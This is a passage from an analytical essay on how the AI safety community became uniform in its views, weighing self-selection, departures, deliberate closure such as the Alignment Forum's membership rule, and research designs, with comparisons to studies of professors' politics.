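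In December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, asked members about the aftermath. About 39% said they had become less engaged over the previous year, and 29% said more engaged. Around 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, but only about 4% had stopped working on EA projects. This suggests that many people distanced themselves from the label without leaving. More respondents had become less engaged than more engaged, which also doesn't fit a simple story of hardening.

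But people who had left altogether had little reason to fill in the survey, so it probably missed many of the departures that matter most. Some respondents complained that the movement paid too much attention to AI. If many people with that complaint left, the movement would have become more focused on AI even if no one had changed their mind.

That possibility is hard to check because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any later rise in support for AI work could equally reflect departures or people changing their minds because of the news. To separate the two, researchers would need to find people who had answered the survey before November 2022, including those who had since left the movement.

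In AI safety, growth has probably diluted the effect of departures, since most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had joined recently. If a field loses its least committed tenth and then doubles its remaining membership with recruits who resemble the original members, its average commitment ends up only about 0.10 standard deviations higher than it started. Evaporative cooling could have had more effect before 2015, when the field was small and growing slowly.

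### The departures of 2026

In 2026 several people left AI companies over safety concerns. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

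Inside an AI company, the people most worried about catastrophe are the ones who slow development. If they leave to join safety groups, the company may become more inclined to build quickly, while those groups gain committed members. Their departure can therefore entrench both sides in opposing positions.

How much a company changes depends on which part of it people leave. Suppose a company of 3,000 people has a safety team of 100, and the 30 most worried people on the team leave. By the figures in the table, average concern on the team falls by half a standard deviation, and the variance falls by about half. But those 30 people are only 1% of the company, so the company's average falls by at most 0.03 standard deviations. A poll of the whole staff would miss the change, yet the company would have lost many of the people most likely to object to a risky decision, which is Hirschman's concern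 more than Yudkowsky's.

Resignations can also prompt those who stay to speak up. Hirschman later studied the fall of East Germany and concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other, because thousands of people fleeing to the West in 1989 encouraged others to protest at home. A public resignation might similarly embolden colleagues who had kept quiet.

Worried people who could be emboldened still worked in the industry. As of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%. With so many worried employees remaining, a few prominent resignations can't have changed the industry's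 average opinion much. Bengio's appeal could have a larger effect if many people follow it.

Measuring the effect would require anonymous surveys of the same employees before and after the departures, with separate results for safety teams. Companies could also compare resignations with normal turnover and count how often staff raise safety objections and how often managers act on them. They would need to survey replacements too, since a team that replaces 30 worried people with 30 who hold similar views will keep about the same average level of concern, though the newcomers may take years to gain as much influence.

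## How a group closes itself deliberately

A group can become more uniform because moderates leave on their own, but members can also make it more uniform by how they treat other people. They can set entry tests, expect newcomers to hold certain beliefs or to have read certain texts, refuse to discuss the subject with outsiders, expel dissenters, or deliberately make membership burdensome. A group is deliberately closed if its members knowingly do several of these things.

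Many open-minded institutions use some of the methods that closed groups use. A medical school has entrance exams and required reading, and it expels students who keep failing. Nobody expects its graduates to share political views as a result, because the exams test whether people can do the work. Closure explains a surprising uniformity of views only if the rules also keep out capable people who think differently.

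### Stigma as a membership fee

In the summer of 1967, college students squatted in the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco and gave away food, clothing and medical care. According to Carvalho's *Religious Clubs* (2018), people with no interest in the movement's ideals came the next year for the free food and rent, and the movement collapsed.

Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained how strict religious groups avoid this fate:

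1. Members produce something they all share, such as mutual aid or a lively congregation, and each person benefits from what the others put in.
2. Free-riders enjoy the benefits without contributing. If there are too many of them, the contributors give up too.
3. The group demands something costly or embarrassing of everyone, such as odd clothes, a strict diet or preaching in public.
4. Most free-riders decide that the benefits aren't worth the embarrassment, and stay away.
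5. The requirement also makes life outside the group less attractive. A man whose clothes mark him as a sect member gets fewer job offers and invitations, so he gives more of his time to the sect.

The self-selection argument assumes that outsiders impose the stigma penalty. In Iannaccone's model, members can choose the penalty themselves, and perfectly rational members may be better off as a result. If members of the AI safety field chose it, the penalty was part of the field's culture, and it would be wrong to say that the field would have been uniform regardless of its culture.

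A demanding requirement can also sort people by traits unrelated to how much they contribute. Carvalho imagines a minority with unusual tastes forming a small group. Free-riding is less of a problem in small groups, so people from the majority want to join, and the minority loses the like-minded company it was looking for. A demanding entry requirement can keep the majority out, because the minority values that company enough to meet it. The rarer the minority's tastes, the more demanding the requirement has to be.

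A group can keep people out by requiring members to entertain "weird" beliefs. Carvalho suggests that some people join such a group without being deeply convinced, because they find its beliefs easy to entertain and expect others who do to be like them. Talk of superintelligence and digital minds could have attracted people to the early rationalists for this reason, without anyone planning it.

### Costly groups in the laboratory

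Iannaccone's theory is hard to test on real sects because some members may simply like sacrifice. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested the theory on 120 students who shared no doctrine and didn't know who else was in their group.

The students played in groups of four, and each divided 10 tokens between a private account and a group account. In the ordinary version of the game, a student earned 1 experimental dollar for each token they kept, while each token given to the group earned every member 0.40, or 1.60 in total. The group therefore did best if everyone gave everything, but each student earned more by keeping their own tokens.

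In the costly version, students first chose how much value their kept tokens would lose, from 5% to 45%. The researchers grouped the four students who chose the smallest losses, then the next four, and so on. Each group's loss was the average of its members' choices, and nobody received the lost money.

The loss applied only to tokens a student kept, so it hurt free-riders most. Giving away a token cost a student $0.55 ($0.95 minus $0.40) at a 5% loss, but only $0.15 at a 45% loss. A student who kept everything was sure of $9.50 in a group with a 5% loss, but only $5.50 in a group with a 45% loss. The other three members of the 45% group would have had to give at least 10 tokens between them to make up the difference.

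In the first costly round, 51 of the 120 students volunteered for more than the minimum loss. Free-riders made up 9% of the members of costly groups and 41% of the others. Half of the students had played the ordinary game first, and none of the 12 who were free-riders in it then chose a costly group.

The researchers also ran sessions in which they randomly assigned 40 other students to groups. Comparing the two sets of sessions helps separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the cost.

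| Average tokens given, out of 10 | Students chose | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| First costly round, costliest groups | 7.00 | 4.06 |
| First costly round, cheapest groups | 1.92 | 4.50 |
| Second costly round, costliest groups | 7.25 | 4.38 |
| Second costly round, cheapest groups | 1.40 | 1.83 |

In the first round, randomly assigned students gave no more in the costliest groups than in the cheapest. The large gap among students who chose their group must therefore have come from who picked which group, or from what they expected of others who had chosen the same one. In the second round, the cost itself seems to have mattered and could explain a little under half of the gap. These numbers are rough, since only 12 students chose the costliest groups in the first round. *Cooperation through unproductive costs*, a summary for general readers, puts giving in the most costly groups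 at around 85%, perhaps because it counts only the very costliest.

Members of costly groups earned slightly more on average, even after subtracting the money they wasted. This happened without any ideology, so an embarrassing requirement doesn't prove that a group's members share a creed. The students in costly groups were unusually generous, but the experiment gives no reason to think they were alike in other ways.

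### How well the model fits AI safety

Many early members of AI safety tried to improve their reputation, which they would have had little reason to do if they were using stigma to keep out free-riders. They adopted a respectable name for the field, and Scott Alexander drew up a list of eminent researchers who shared their worries. Free-riders also had little to gain in the early years, when the field had few jobs and not much money.

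A later version of the model fits the search for respectability better. Carvalho describes work with Mark Koyama in which religious groups in high-wage places tend to relax their embarrassing rules, because members who fit into the wider society can earn and donate more. People in AI safety had a similar reason to want respectable colleagues, since a researcher whom machine learning experts take seriously can influence how companies build AI.

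Writing forum posts instead of papers did work like Iannaccone's fifth step, whether or not anyone intended it to. A researcher who does this for three years has few publications, so academic jobs are harder to get and jobs inside the field look better by comparison.

### Writing for each other

In March 2023 Krueger published *Publish or Perish*, a short account of his conversations with safety researchers outside academia, which he called "stylized". He had urged them to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

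Krueger then offered the cynical thought that not publishing is "a really good way to create a moat around your research". Anyone interested has to approach the people who did the work, and nobody more skilled can outdo them. He added that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

Only one of the replies he received, the remark about already working with everyone worth talking to, sounds like closure. The others describe a lack of skill and time. One commenter thought it much more plausible that academic publishing wasn't worth the effort, or that people exaggerated the effort because the process is boring. Another pointed out that anyone can read a forum post by following a link, while many journals charge for access.

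A post that is free to read can still be hard for outsiders to use. A commenter who had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning said that some dismissed them because they had never heard of the author, and others couldn't tell what the articles were supposed to mean. Another commenter worried that researchers who never write a peer-reviewed paper don't learn how, and so can't move to academic venues later. Habits like these can keep a field separate for years without anyone deciding to exclude outsiders.

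### The Alignment Forum's membership rule

The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research that the LessWrong team launched in 2018, has a deliberate barrier. Its guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, says that membership is "very selective" and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The moderators were likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's work. In 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum.

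In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an organizer listed some early ways to become a member. People could write good comments on LessWrong, be known to the organizer for good alignment work, or attend an event whose participants the team thought should be members. Name recognition and event invitations favor people who already have connections.

A machine learning PhD student named Peter described trying to join the forum as an outsider in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. He applied three times and never heard back, although he was writing a review of research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models) with a forum member, Owen Shen. When they finished it in April 2021, Shen had to post it, and Peter couldn't answer comments on it there. He thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get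 into the forum.

A moderator apologized, called the block on replies a bug, and explained that the team used applications only as information when deciding whom to invite. But the moderator defended keeping the forum closed, because almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open one. The moderator wrote that for these researchers, the forum's closed nature was "almost the full value-add".

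That explicitly describes deliberate closure, although the stated purpose was to keep out poor work rather than disagreement. The forum is also far from fully closed. Everything on it appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* page, and anyone can join the discussion there. From August 2021, non-members could also submit posts to the forum for review. One member concluded that the forum was easier to contribute to than academic venues, but that academics would never see it that way.

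Judging quality without published criteria leaves room for bias. Someone who helped design the forum wrote that the team had kept standards very high "and therefore opaque", and had tried to make up for this by making membership matter as little as possible. They conceded that this wasn't working well.

Peter also objected to having to go through LessWrong, which he considered a rationality discussion site with political baggage. He wrote that candidates for professorships still avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in job talks because they would lose the offer. Posting on LessWrong was therefore riskier for an academic than for a regular reader, much like the entry costs in Carvalho's model. The moderator agreed that the association was a risk, but said the forum would have had too few participants without LessWrong's readers. The team thus accepted the risk for practical reasons, not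 as a test of loyalty.

The forum's reading list is weaker evidence of closure. The guide recommended four series of posts, by researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and elsewhere, because they covered several different approaches. It didn't require readers to agree with them. One newcomer started with the first series, from MIRI, and found it a confusing introduction.

### A shared outlook and a small circle

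Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge, in research that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, presented as a talk. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Four kinds of activity keep it going:

- web forums and careers advice
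- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

A student might discover AI safety through a reading group, find a forum, follow careers advice to join a technology company, and then read papers about it on the forum in the evenings.

This describes how people with quite different temperaments could come to share an outlook. But forums, careers advice and prizes bring people in, so they are better evidence of recruitment and conversion than of closure. It is also not unusual for a field to have its own way of producing knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina described such "epistemic cultures" among particle physicists and molecular biologists.

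The journal First Monday published the study in a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, the venues Krueger recommended have barriers too.

The Transformer article goes further than Ahmed and colleagues by claiming that the field is walled off on purpose, but much of its evidence is about how close researchers are to each other. They live in a few cities, and some only live with, date and talk online to other researchers. That may well produce groupthink, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to keep others out. The article's one example of a formal barrier is the Alignment Forum, and its account of why researchers don't publish comes from Krueger's post, so it adds little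 independent evidence of intent.

The article also gives practical reasons for working with familiar people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. If people expect AI to transform the world within a few years, these are sensible reasons to skip peer review and hire people they know. An outsider would find the field just as hard to enter, but could get in by becoming known, whatever their views.

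Some people close to the field describe pressure to conform. Dan H, an EA Forum user who started a PhD at Berkeley, called the Bay Area EA community working on AI risk a monoculture whose members defer too much. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people studying AI safety assume any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, a belief he says "approaches dogma". Both published their criticisms on the EA Forum, so the community at least gave them a place to disagree.

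### Outreach and criticism

The EA Forum is open to anyone and expensive to run. In *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?*, one user complained about spending $2 million a year on "a glorified subreddit". Someone replied that the responsible team's budget had been much smaller before 2022. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The recipients include universities, and the total covers research as well as outreach.

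A group can spend money to attract recruits and still be closed. Mormons send missionaries worldwide and still expect converts to give up coffee and alcohol. Iannaccone's model was meant for groups like this, whose members want converts but not free-riders. A large outreach budget therefore shows that people in AI safety want the field to grow, but not that they want it to become more varied.

How members treat critics is a better test of whether a group is closing itself deliberately. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. It gave one of the top prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. A group that punishes dissent would be unlikely to do this, though a funder that picks the winners also decides which criticisms are respectable.

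The community also lets hostile outsiders be heard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the case for AI catastrophe on the website of their company, Mechanize, and a user who liked the essay reposted it on the EA Forum. They complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", which makes its arguments hard to answer. Because this complaint comes from opponents, it is useful evidence against the idea that members must accept a fixed creed. But one commenter answered their demand for empirical evidence from the community's own canon, saying that Yudkowsky had anticipated it in the Sequences and linking to a page on "logical rudeness".

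On balance, the evidence shows selective institutions and inward-looking habits, but little sign that members had to hold particular beliefs and no sign that anyone organized expulsions. The Alignment Forum is the only one of these cases where people clearly chose a barrier for its own sake, and its effect on opinions depends on whose work the members liked.

### The people make the place

The self-selection argument treats a field's culture and its recruits as separate causes. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organization's people largely determine how it behaves. In his attraction-selection-attrition theory, which Jackson and Chung (2008) summarize in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, an organization attracts people who resemble its members, the members choose similar applicants, and people who don't fit leave. The organization's people therefore become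 more alike over time.

The best-known test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations. Managers in the same organization were more alike in personality than chance would explain, and personality also differed by industry. But with about 90 managers per organization, a test of a single trait would usually detect a difference between organizations even if the employer accounted for only half a percent of the variation in that trait. The result therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that colleagues are strikingly similar.

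Occupation may explain some of the similarity. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations, and found that personalities were similar within organizations and within occupations. AI safety is closer to an occupation than to a single organization, so one would expect some similarity among its researchers.

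Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, followed German workers from 2005 to 2017, so they could study joining, leaving and staying separately. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who differed most from others in their occupation were more likely to leave. People who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike. Entry selection, exit selection and a form of conversion can therefore all operate at once in respectable jobs.

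Other tests gave Schneider's hypothesis less support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, researchers gave people job offers from two organizations and compared those who accepted each. The two groups differed in need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no link between how well employees' personalities matched and who left. These results make it unlikely that the process is strong everywhere.

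In AI safety, early recruits could have influenced who joined later by deciding what counted as good work. The post *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the movements behind the field grew out of academics and technology workers who worked individually. Their culture came to reward careful reasoning and "lone genius" research more than building companies or coordinating people. Someone good at running things might then have found the field unwelcoming, even without a rule against managers. Such preferences can change, and funders have lately become wary of unconventional people, but by then people who suited the earlier preferences may already hold the senior posts.

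A rule that requires approval from several members can magnify a mild preference. Suppose that half of all applicants write in the founders' style, and that a typical member approves 30% of those applicants and 10% of the rest. If one member decides on each applicant, three-quarters of those admitted will write like the founders. If two members must independently approve, the chances of admission fall to 9% and 1%, and nine-tenths of those admitted will write like the founders. The members could still believe that they were judging only quality.

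The unusual people who joined first may have later written rules that favored people like themselves. In that case, closure would be a late effect of entry selection, and it would be partly a mistake to ask which of the two made the field uniform. But it would be surprising if people who enjoy disagreement wrote such rules.

Ridicule could also have led the group to close itself even if its members had ordinary temperaments. When academics mock a subject, the people working on it have a good reason to stop writing for academics and to set up a forum where they don't have to defend the premise every time.

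## How to tell selection, departure and closure apart

Ridicule may lead a group to shut itself off, and the closed group may then turn away people whom ridicule would have deterred anyway. Different histories can therefore produce the same membership, so a survey of current members can't distinguish between them. But selection, departure and closure imply different patterns among applicants, newcomers and people who have left.

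### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Stigma selected contrarians | Friends and shared reading brought people in | Moderates left | Members kept others out | Members changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' views on the day they join | Unusual, even among people with no friends in the field | Close to those of whoever recruited them | Varied | Close to members' views | Varied |
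| Rejected applicants | Much like those accepted | Much like those accepted | Much like those accepted | Different views from equally able people who got in | Much like those accepted |
| People who leave, and their reasons | No particular views; pay, family, boredom | Few friends in the field | Less committed; disagreement or lost faith | Dissenters; pressure, lost funding or expulsion | No particular views; pay, family, boredom |
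| Members' views over time | Stable | Stable | Stable for each person, though the average rises | Stable | Move toward the group's average |
| Newcomers after the stigma falls | More ordinary | Much as before, while friends do the recruiting | Varied, as before | Much as before, though applicants are more varied | Varied, as before |

Measuring newcomers is an obvious first step. It is most informative if they turn out to be nearly as varied as the public, because any uniformity among veterans must then come from departures or changes of mind. Finding that newcomers already resemble members would be less informative, because three of the five explanations predict it.

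Rejected applicants are the best evidence on closure. If applicants with unusual opinions get in less often than others who do equally well on a skills test, members are screening for opinions. But members can also close a field without rejecting anyone, because people who expect to be unwelcome don't apply.

The bottom row holds only if nothing changes except the stigma. But a field that gains respect usually gains salaries too, and salaries attract different people. This complicates any comparison of AI safety's own cohorts.

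### Accounting for a change in the average

Suppose 100 members rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 10, and their average is 6.0. Over the next two years, some members leave, some change their minds, and new people join.

| Step | Members | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 6.00 | |
| 20 people averaging 4.0 leave | 80 | 6.50 | +0.50 (exit) |
| The 80 who stay become more convinced | 80 | 6.80 | +0.30 (conversion) |
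| 40 people averaging 5.5 join | 120 | 6.37 | −0.43 (entry) |

The entry figure is the newcomers' share of the new group multiplied by the gap between their average and that of the people who stayed, or 40/120 × (5.5 − 6.8). The three changes add up to 0.37. Anyone who compared only the first and last averages would see this small rise and miss the 0.80 that exit and conversion together added.

The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the newcomers arrive before the others change their minds, entry lowers the average by 0.33 and conversion raises it by only 0.20, because the people who changed their minds are two-thirds of the group. The total is the same either way, but researchers should say which order they used, especially in a fast-growing field.

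Newcomers in this example pull the average down, but this isn't evidence against self-selection, because the self-selection argument compares people who join with people who don't. If the public averages 3.0, newcomers at 5.5 are still 2.5 points above it. Data on applicants can divide that gap. Suppose 100 people applied, with an average of 5.0, and members accepted 40 who averaged 5.5. Then 2.0 of the gap comes from who applied and 0.5 from whom the members chose.

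The same method works for homogeneity. Suppose the leavers, the stayers and the newcomers each have a variance of 1 within their own group. The original group's variance is 2, because the gap between leavers and stayers adds another 1. The departures cut it to 1. Conversion doesn't change it if everyone who stays moves by the same amount. The newcomers then raise it to about 1.38. The members end up more alike than at the start, entirely because of the departures.

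To do these sums, researchers need to track individuals by name or number. They need earlier answers from people who later left, two sets of answers from people who stayed, and answers from newcomers on arrival. Anonymous surveys at the start and end would give only the 6.0 and the 6.37. Surveys also miss anyone who joins and leaves between them, which could be a serious gap in a field with as many recent recruits as AI safety.

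The timing of a survey can also make conversion look like exit. The 20 leavers might have averaged 6.0 at the first survey, lost faith over the next year and then resigned. A researcher who surveyed them just before they left would record an average of 4.0 and attribute the change to their departure, even though they had changed their minds while still members.

Even perfect figures wouldn't show why the 20 people left. A researcher who resigns out of boredom and one whose manager quietly ends their contract over a disagreement both count as departures. Telling voluntary exits from forced ones requires interviews with the leavers or records of funding, complaints and dismissals. Interviews alone may mislead, since people who still need references have reason to be polite about their former colleagues.

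### Why friends' behavior is hard to interpret

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that one generally can't infer influence from data on who knows whom. If people take up AI safety soon after their friends do, that alone doesn't show that the friends influenced them.

They start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Ian jumps after his friend Joey. Joey might have inspired him. Or a taste for thrills could have led both of them to jump, and also to love roller coasters, which is how they became friends. Or they might both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 as it collapses.

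The roller-coaster case causes the most trouble, because nobody has measured the boys' appetite for thrills. The problem arises in four steps:

1. People with a similar appetite for thrills tend to become friends.
2. Joey's jump is therefore evidence about Joey's appetite for thrills.
3. Because Ian is Joey's friend, it is also evidence about Ian's.
4. Ian's appetite for thrills affects whether he jumps later.

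Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. Controlling for Ian's past behavior doesn't solve the problem, and controlling for a long list of other characteristics solves it only if the list captures the hidden trait. Assuming that every relationship is linear isn't enough either. If the hidden trait is a taste for strange ideas, two friends who share it could take up AI safety a year apart without either influencing the other.

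Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a way around this in a 2007 study of obesity. Sometimes one person names another as a friend but isn't named in return. If influence is real, the person who did the naming should follow the other's behavior, rather than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone. About 77% of the simulations still showed a difference in the direction that influence would predict, when about half should have if the test worked. This happened because people in the simulations preferred to name friends who were near the middle of the range on the hidden trait.

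Copying between friends can also create a false link between a fixed trait and an opinion. In another simulation, people started with opinions assigned by coin flip, then repeatedly copied a random friend. They were more likely to be friends with people who shared a fixed trait, but the trait had no effect on opinions. Before long the trait predicted opinions anyway, and the link reversed direction during a single run. Copying could explain AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers' regard for liberty helped to predict their views on a pause, if libertarians in the field mostly talk to each other.

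*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a second nearly universal problem. For example, colleagues who become worried about AI in the same month may all have tried the same new chatbot. Researchers can address hidden traits by measuring them, but the data are expensive, and existing social network records rarely include enough.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest some partial remedies. It is enough for researchers to measure all the shared traits that affect the behavior, or all those that affect who becomes friends. An organization that assigned desks by lottery would meet the second condition for office neighbors, since no hidden trait could affect who sat together.

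Another approach is to compare with someone who is just as similar but has no influence. Felix Elwert and Christakis used ex-wives this way to study whether a wife's death raises her husband's risk of dying. A man's ex-wife probably resembles him about as much as his current wife does, so any extra effect of the current wife's death is more likely to be real. For AI safety, researchers could compare a recruit's close friends with people of similar background from the same college whom the recruit never met, although these strangers are probably less like the recruit than the friends are.

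Researchers can also test for influence without looking at who is friends with whom. They divide everyone into two random halves, check whether one half's past behavior predicts the other half's later behavior, and repeat this many times with new halves. On average, the prediction should work only if people influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas offer this as a demonstration and warn that it may rarely detect anything in practice.

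### Designs that help

Measuring people before they enter rules out the effects of membership. The Freedom Summer application forms did this for civil rights volunteers, and a training program for alignment researchers could do it by asking applicants about their politics, their beliefs about AI and how much they mind ridicule. The program would have to follow the people it rejected as well as those it accepted. But many applicants have read the field's forums for years, so even an application form may come too late. Surveying first-year university students would avoid this problem, but it would include thousands who never take an interest in AI.

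A good test of conversion is to compare applicants a program narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose the program scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 70 are nearly the same, so if two years later those just above the line hold different views from those just below it, the program or what followed from it probably caused the difference.

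To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 applicants on each side of the acceptance cutoff. The result would apply only to borderline candidates, and rejected applicants who joined the field by another route would shrink the difference. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the scoring was fair. To test that, researchers could send assessors applications that differ only in the opinions the applicant expresses.

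Traits fixed before entry, such as country of birth or being an eldest child, also rule out conversion. The surplus of firstborns among Scott Alexander's readers could still have come from later-borns losing interest, so researchers should check whether new readers show the same surplus as long-time ones.

The ideal test is a sudden rise or fall in a field's stigma that leaves its pay and the evidence for its claims unchanged. People who joined in the following months should then differ in their tolerance of disapproval from those who joined just before. The release of ChatGPT is not a good test because it changed the evidence, the job market and AI safety's reputation together.

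### Why American professors lean left

Researchers have applied several of these designs to the politics of American professors. *Why are professors liberal?* (Gross and Fosse, 2012) reports that from 2000 to 2008, 43% of the professors in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, described themselves as liberal or extremely liberal, and 9% as conservative or extremely conservative. Neil Gross and Solon Simmons found nearly the same shares, 44% and 9%, in a specialized survey of professors.

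Almost half of professors therefore fell somewhere in between. Their political views also varied considerably more than other people's. Gross and Fosse attribute this to the small number of professors in the sample, but with 326 of them, the sampling error in the spread should be less than about 10%. The profession may therefore be another case where the average view is shifted a lot but members still differ from one another.

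Gross and Fosse used survey data from 1974 to 2008 to ask which characteristics account for the political gap between professors and other Americans. Suppose, for example, that 60% of professors and 25% of other people have no religion, and that people without a religion are on average one point more liberal on a seven-point scale than people with one. Religion would then account for 0.35 points of the gap.

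According to Inside Higher Ed, four characteristics together explained 43% of the gap. Professors were more likely than others to have advanced degrees, to earn little for their level of education, to tolerate controversial ideas, and to be Jewish, be non-religious or belong to a faith other than theologically conservative Protestantism. Growing up in a city and having fewer children made a smaller difference.

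The self-selection argument is about willingness to bear disapproval for one's own ideas, which is different from tolerance of other people's controversial ideas. The survey also reached professors after they had entered the profession. Years in a university might have made them more tolerant or less religious, so even the explained 43% could include some conversion. And advanced degrees explain little without a reason why people who hold them lean left.

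Gross and Fosse proposed that the profession's reputation accounts for the rest. *Self-selection and “liberal” professions* (2015) describes the idea that the public sees universities as welcoming to the left, and young people choose careers accordingly. History News Network's *Professor Is a Label That Leans to the Left* reports that Gross saw the same process in other jobs, with liberals dominating journalism and social work while policing, farming and dentistry attracted more conservatives.

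In a later book, Gross traced the reputation back about a century. According to a review in AAUP's *Small Fish, Big Pond*, he gave a central role to the founding of the American Association of University Professors in 1915, when a public debate about academic freedom showed that at least a few professors held views that might need protection. Later controversies, such as Senator McCarthy's campaign against communists, strengthened that impression. A small early lean could thus have grown as each generation chose careers by reputation.

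People can self-select into a field without being unusually tolerant of disapproval. Liberal students, for example, can enter academia because they expect to be comfortable there. Similarly, once AI safety had a reputation for attracting libertarian programmers, it could have kept attracting them after the ridicule stopped.

Gross and Fosse admitted that their theory was "not directly testable with our data". In *Why Professors Are Liberal*, the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal dominance in universities, objected that Gross and Fosse's study couldn't distinguish conservatives who dislike academia from those who face or expect discrimination.

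### Career plans before the first class

Keskintürk's *The Politics of Aspiration* (2026) has much better evidence on timing. He analyzed surveys of 9.5 million American students who started college between 1976 and 2010. The students stated their politics and intended careers before their first classes, when professors and employers had had little chance to influence them.

The students' politics already differed by intended career. In the surveys from 2005 to 2010, those planning to become college teachers, artists, writers or social workers were among the most liberal. Those planning to become soldiers, clergy or farmers were among the most conservative. Keskintürk measured how much knowing a student's politics reduces uncertainty about their intended career. In 2010, the reduction was 71% as large as for race and 22% as large as for sex.

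Family background explained little of the link. College choice and intended major explained most of it, although some of the link remained among students at the same college with the same major. Students state their major and career plan on the same form, so choosing a major may be part of the same decision as choosing a career rather than a cause of it.

Keskintürk also compared the students' plans with the party registrations of people working in each occupation, and found a correlation of about 0.9. Occupations that attract liberal 18-year-olds tend to have liberal workers. But the correlation shows only that the pattern is similar in both groups. It would be the same even if working life doubled every political gap between occupations.

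The link between politics and career plans was two to three times as strong among students from the richest families as among those from the poorest. Keskintürk suggests that political fit is a luxury that people pursue once they feel financially secure. The same could be true of unpopular causes. If early AI safety recruits came disproportionately from well-off families, family money might explain their willingness to join better than temperament does.

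Keskintürk's data support self-selection more strongly than Gross and Fosse's do. The National Association of Scholars' *Why is the professoriate predominantly liberal?* describes a working paper by Fosse, Gross and Jeremy Freese that similarly found robust support for only one of many explanations, self-selection. But Keskintürk didn't follow individual students into their careers, so he can't show how many would-be professors universities later turned away or drove out.

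### The mock applicants

Joseph Ma, Gross and Fosse looked for discrimination at the entrance to the profession. They emailed directors of graduate studies in sociology, political science, economics, history and literature in the names of invented students who were thinking of applying. Some of the emails mentioned work on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, and others mentioned work on John McCain's.

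The directors answered McCain's volunteers as quickly and warmly as Obama's. UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017) reports that the replies showed no statistically or substantively significant evidence of bias. Differences in students' abilities could hide a bias in real admissions data, but not here, because the researchers controlled what the emails said.

Gross told The Harvard Crimson that the research showed "no direct discrimination against conservatives in the graduate student application process". That claim is too strong, because answering an email takes a director almost no effort, while admitting a student uses one of a few places. Many directors probably had standard replies ready, and all of them answered under their own names.

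The emails also made bias less likely to show. The imaginary students fitted the usual picture of a liberal academic in most respects and mentioned the campaign only at the end of the third paragraph. A critic in the National Association of Scholars' *A Flawed Experiment* called the experiment an ingenious idea that had "foundered on the details". Still, a director strongly hostile to Republicans could have ignored the email or answered coldly, and there was no sign that this was common. The result is good evidence against open hostility at first contact in five disciplines, but it is little evidence about admission, hiring or promotion.

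### What psychologists said they would do

The experiment also left out psychology, where the argument about discrimination has been fiercest. Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, invited all 1,939 people on a professional society's mailing list to take two surveys, which drew 508 and 292 responses.

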